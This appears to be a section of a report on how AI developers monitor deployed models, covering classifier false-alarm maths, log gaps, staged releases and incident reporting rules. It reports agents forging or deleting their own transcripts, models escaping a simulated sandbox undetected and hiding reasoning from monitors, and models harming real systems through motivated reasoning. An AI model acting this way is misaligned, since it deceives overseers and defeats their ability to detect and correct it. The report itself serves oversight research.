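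A developer can close the account of a customer who is running a fraud, but a fault that appears among ordinary users calls for a change to the system, such as a new filter, different instructions, more training or a rollback to the previous version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after the summer's incidents, the company changed its containment and monitoring and developed new practices for outside evaluators.

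Developers seldom publish a failure rate at which they would withdraw a model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is unusually specific. A numerical limit would be harder to dismiss when a popular release goes wrong, and deployment simulation could help set one. A developer might promise to restore the old version if confirmed cases stay above three times the simulation's forecast for two days.

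### A thousand failures and a hundred thousand flags

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and one in every 100,000 contains a certain failure, for a total of 1,000 cases a day. If the classifier flags 80% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the harmless conversations (its false-positive rate), it flags 800 real cases and about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real.

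Checking every flag at five minutes each would take 1,050 people working eight-hour shifts. A slower second classifier can reduce the number of flags people need to check. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, 720 real cases and 1,000 false alarms remain, which 18 people can check, but another 80 real cases are missed. The second classifier will do worse than this if it fails on the same wording as the first.

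A developer may want to know how common the failure is, rather than find each case. This share of conversations is its prevalence. Flags come from real cases at a rate of sensitivity × prevalence, and from harmless conversations at a rate of false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Adding the two and solving for the prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

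In the example, the flag rate is 0.100799%. Subtracting 0.1% leaves 0.000799%, and dividing that by 0.799 gives the correct rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

The formula is extremely sensitive to a mistake in the false-positive rate. If that rate is really 0.11% but the developer believes it is 0.1%, the classifier will flag about 110,800 conversations. The formula then treats the extra 10,000 false alarms as signs of real failures, and gives 13,500 cases a day instead of 1,000. If the rate is really 0.09%, the formula gives a negative number of cases. The same mistake matters much less for common behaviour:

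| Real cases per day | Share of flags that are real, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Estimated cases if the rate is 0.11% but the developer assumes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 89% | 1,012,000 |
| 100,000 | 44% | 112,500 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 13,500 |

For the rarest behaviour, measuring the false-positive rate more precisely is impractical. The developer would need about 1.5 billion correctly labelled harmless conversations to keep the resulting error in the last row below 20%.

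Checking a random sample of the flags is much easier. Reviewers who examine 10,000 of the 100,800 will find about 79 real cases, give or take 17. Scaling up gives about 800 real flags, and dividing by the sensitivity gives 1,000 cases. This method doesn't use the false-positive rate, but the reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms in the sample, they will add 99 false cases to the 79 real ones.

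The estimate also depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which is hard to measure on live traffic. The unflagged conversations contain only 200 missed cases among almost 100 million, so someone who read a million of them would find two on average. Developers can instead measure sensitivity on examples they have collected or written, but these may be easier to recognise than the cases users produce. If the classifier catches 20% of live cases instead of 80%, the 800 correct flags imply a total of 4,000 failures.

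### What the counts can support

Monitoring can give a useful rate for behaviour that is common and visible in the text, such as refusing harmless requests, because these errors are small enough. For rarer behaviour, a developer can often measure changes in the rate more reliably than the rate itself, because a constant error affects every day's count equally.

If the failure in the example became twice as common, the classifier would flag 800 more conversations a day. The daily total would normally vary by about 320 through chance alone, so the increase would be noticeable within a few days. But a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.1008% would add the same number of flags. If the classifier is looking for chemical weapons, students asking more chemistry questions during exam season might be enough to cause such a rise. Developers can rerun the classifier on a fixed set of old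 conversations to check that it has not changed, but this will not show how it handles new topics or a new model's style.

Monitoring can also establish that a failure exists, since one confirmed case is enough to show it. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. This is good evidence that the threat is more than theoretical, but it does not show how many attempts got through.

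Comparing the cases found by two monitors can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one monitor finds 100 cases, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The first monitor found half of the second's cases, so if the two work independently, it probably found about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 200. Together the monitors found 140 different cases, so they missed about 60. In practice, both are likely to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed cases too low.

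### What the log leaves out

A classifier checks for the kinds of behaviour its developer has defined. Developers can find other kinds by summarising conversations in bulk and looking for patterns, as Anthropic began doing in early 2025 for models that operate a computer. Its system summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries. This can expose, for example, a click farm, which generates fake interest in advertisements through many requests that look harmless individually. Someone still has to recognise the pattern as a problem, which is harder when nobody has thought of that kind of harm.

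The log may have gaps that nobody knows about. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of one chemical and biological risk as a result. If a monitor stops working, it records fewer failures, which looks like an improvement. A developer can guard against this by sending known harmful conversations through the live system every day and checking that the monitor flags them.

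Agents may also tamper with the record of their actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they had about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked into how to forge, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a grader would read them. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A separate log of network traffic, beyond the agents' reach, would have made such forgeries easier to detect.

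Even a complete and accurate log of conversations doesn't record what happens after the user leaves. If someone stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice and falls ill a month later, the developer has a record of the advice but not of the illness. The developer sees nothing when people run a model from published weights on their own computers.

Some harm is also too gradual or too thinly spread to appear in any single conversation. A tutoring chatbot might leave students slightly less able to work alone, even if every answer it gave was correct and polite. Detecting this would take a study that followed students with and without the chatbot for months and tested them all without it.

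Logs often don't show what caused a failure, either. Henry notes that METR could not question the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face activity, and that OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore could not replay the events with one detail changed, which is the most direct way to test an explanation.

Explanations of an incident can also change. Mowshowitz's list of criticisms of Anthropic includes a letter to Congress in which the company blamed its models' attacks on real systems on a misconfigured test environment rather than on misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. In its statement of August 31, it blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system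 cards, so it knew about these tendencies before the incidents, but it had not foreseen what they would lead to in a misconfigured environment.

A clean record also covers only the conditions that occurred. A year without a serious failure supports a strong claim about another year with the same model, users and tools, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen when the agent can first make payments, or just after someone publishes a new way around its safeguards.

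### Models that are harder to monitor

Monitors usually read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), based on a literature review and 25 expert interviews, concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers intervened. AISI's tests since then support this conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

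One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed only problems that would take six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave subjects out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

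In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

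The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This suggests that a stronger sandbox can stop some escapes and make the others easier to detect. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

If models write down less of their thinking, developers could look at their internal activity instead. Concern about unwritten reasoning is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, has turned towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the update, the team is working on monitors for misaligned thinking that a model never puts into words. Anthropic already runs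 some monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

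The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' agreement with the low rating offers little reassurance about future models, because capability is what is most likely to change. In the risk report, Anthropic itself considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent such harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected.

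### Catching it in time

Detection limits harm only if someone can still stop the harm or undo it. If a shopping agent orders the wrong shoes, checking the log overnight is enough, because the customer can return them. The same check is nearly useless against an agent that publishes a company's medical records. Detection also requires the monitor to be running, and Henry points out that OpenAI was not running the monitor it says would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in.

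A monitor that blocks actions before they take effect can prevent irreversible harm, but its false alarms interrupt people's work. If it wrongly blocks one action in 1,000, an agent that takes 1,000 actions to finish a task has a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption. Developers therefore have reason to save blocking for the most dangerous actions, such as deleting a database or sending data outside the company, and to check the rest afterwards. This requires knowing in advance which actions are dangerous.

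A staged release limits the harm a failure can do before the developer finds and fixes it. The developer gives a new model to a small share of users, checks the results and widens access in steps. In the example of the service with 100 million daily conversations, a failure that affects one conversation in 100,000 and takes three days to find and fix will occur 3,000 times after a full release. If the new model handles only 1% of the traffic, the failure will occur 30 times, provided that engineers can find it just as fast with a hundredth of the data.

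Choosing that 1% at random also gives the developer a comparison group, which makes it easier to identify the cause of a change. Suppose the failure is twice as common in the new model, at two in 100,000 conversations, and the developer compares a million conversations a day with each version. The classifier will produce about 1,000 false alarms in each group, which would hide the difference in the raw counts. Reviewers who check every flag will confirm about 16 failures in the new model and 8 in the old one on the first day, which could be chance. After a week the totals will be about 112 and 56, and the difference is almost certainly real. Exam season cannot explain the difference, because both groups used the service at the same time.

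Staged release is worse at catching very rare or slow failures. A failure that affects one conversation in 10 million would occur about once every ten days in that 1% of traffic, so a two-week trial could easily miss it. Attackers may not target a model until everyone can use it. A first group of trusted partners gives weaker evidence than a random group, because partners may use the model more carefully than the public.

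A developer can go back to the old version only if it is still ready to run, and even then the switch takes time. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. A rollback stops new failures but does not recover a deleted file or undo the effects of bad advice that someone has already followed. It may also bring back faults that the new version had fixed, so it can be better to keep the new model and switch off one tool. Developers have neither option for models whose weights have been published.

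### Evidence from outside the company

Outsiders learn about many failures from the press. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, relies heavily on news reports, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. These collections are good for finding kinds of failure that testers had not considered, but poor for comparing products, because journalists write more about famous companies and dramatic events. If the press reports 5% of 1,000 failures at a well-known company and 0.1% of 10,000 at an obscure one, a database based on those reports will list 50 failures for the first company and 10 for the second, although the second had ten times as many.

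The entries also don't include how often people used each system, so a rising count may only reflect rising use. Even an official reporting channel would probably miss most cases. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported, although doctors had long had a system for reporting them. AI failures may be harder to report than side effects, because patients know which pill they took, but someone who gets bad financial advice may not know that a chatbot wrote it.

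In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office tested chatbots covertly, a method that does not depend on a company's logs or on users' complaints.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

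A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. Companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. The EU AI Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the main rules for those systems until December 2027 or later.

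The deadlines make it harder for a company to keep quiet about an incident for months. But each deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring will have less to report than a careful one. The regulator can partly correct for this by comparing companies' reports with complaints from users and victims, and by asking any company that reports no incidents how it has looked for them.
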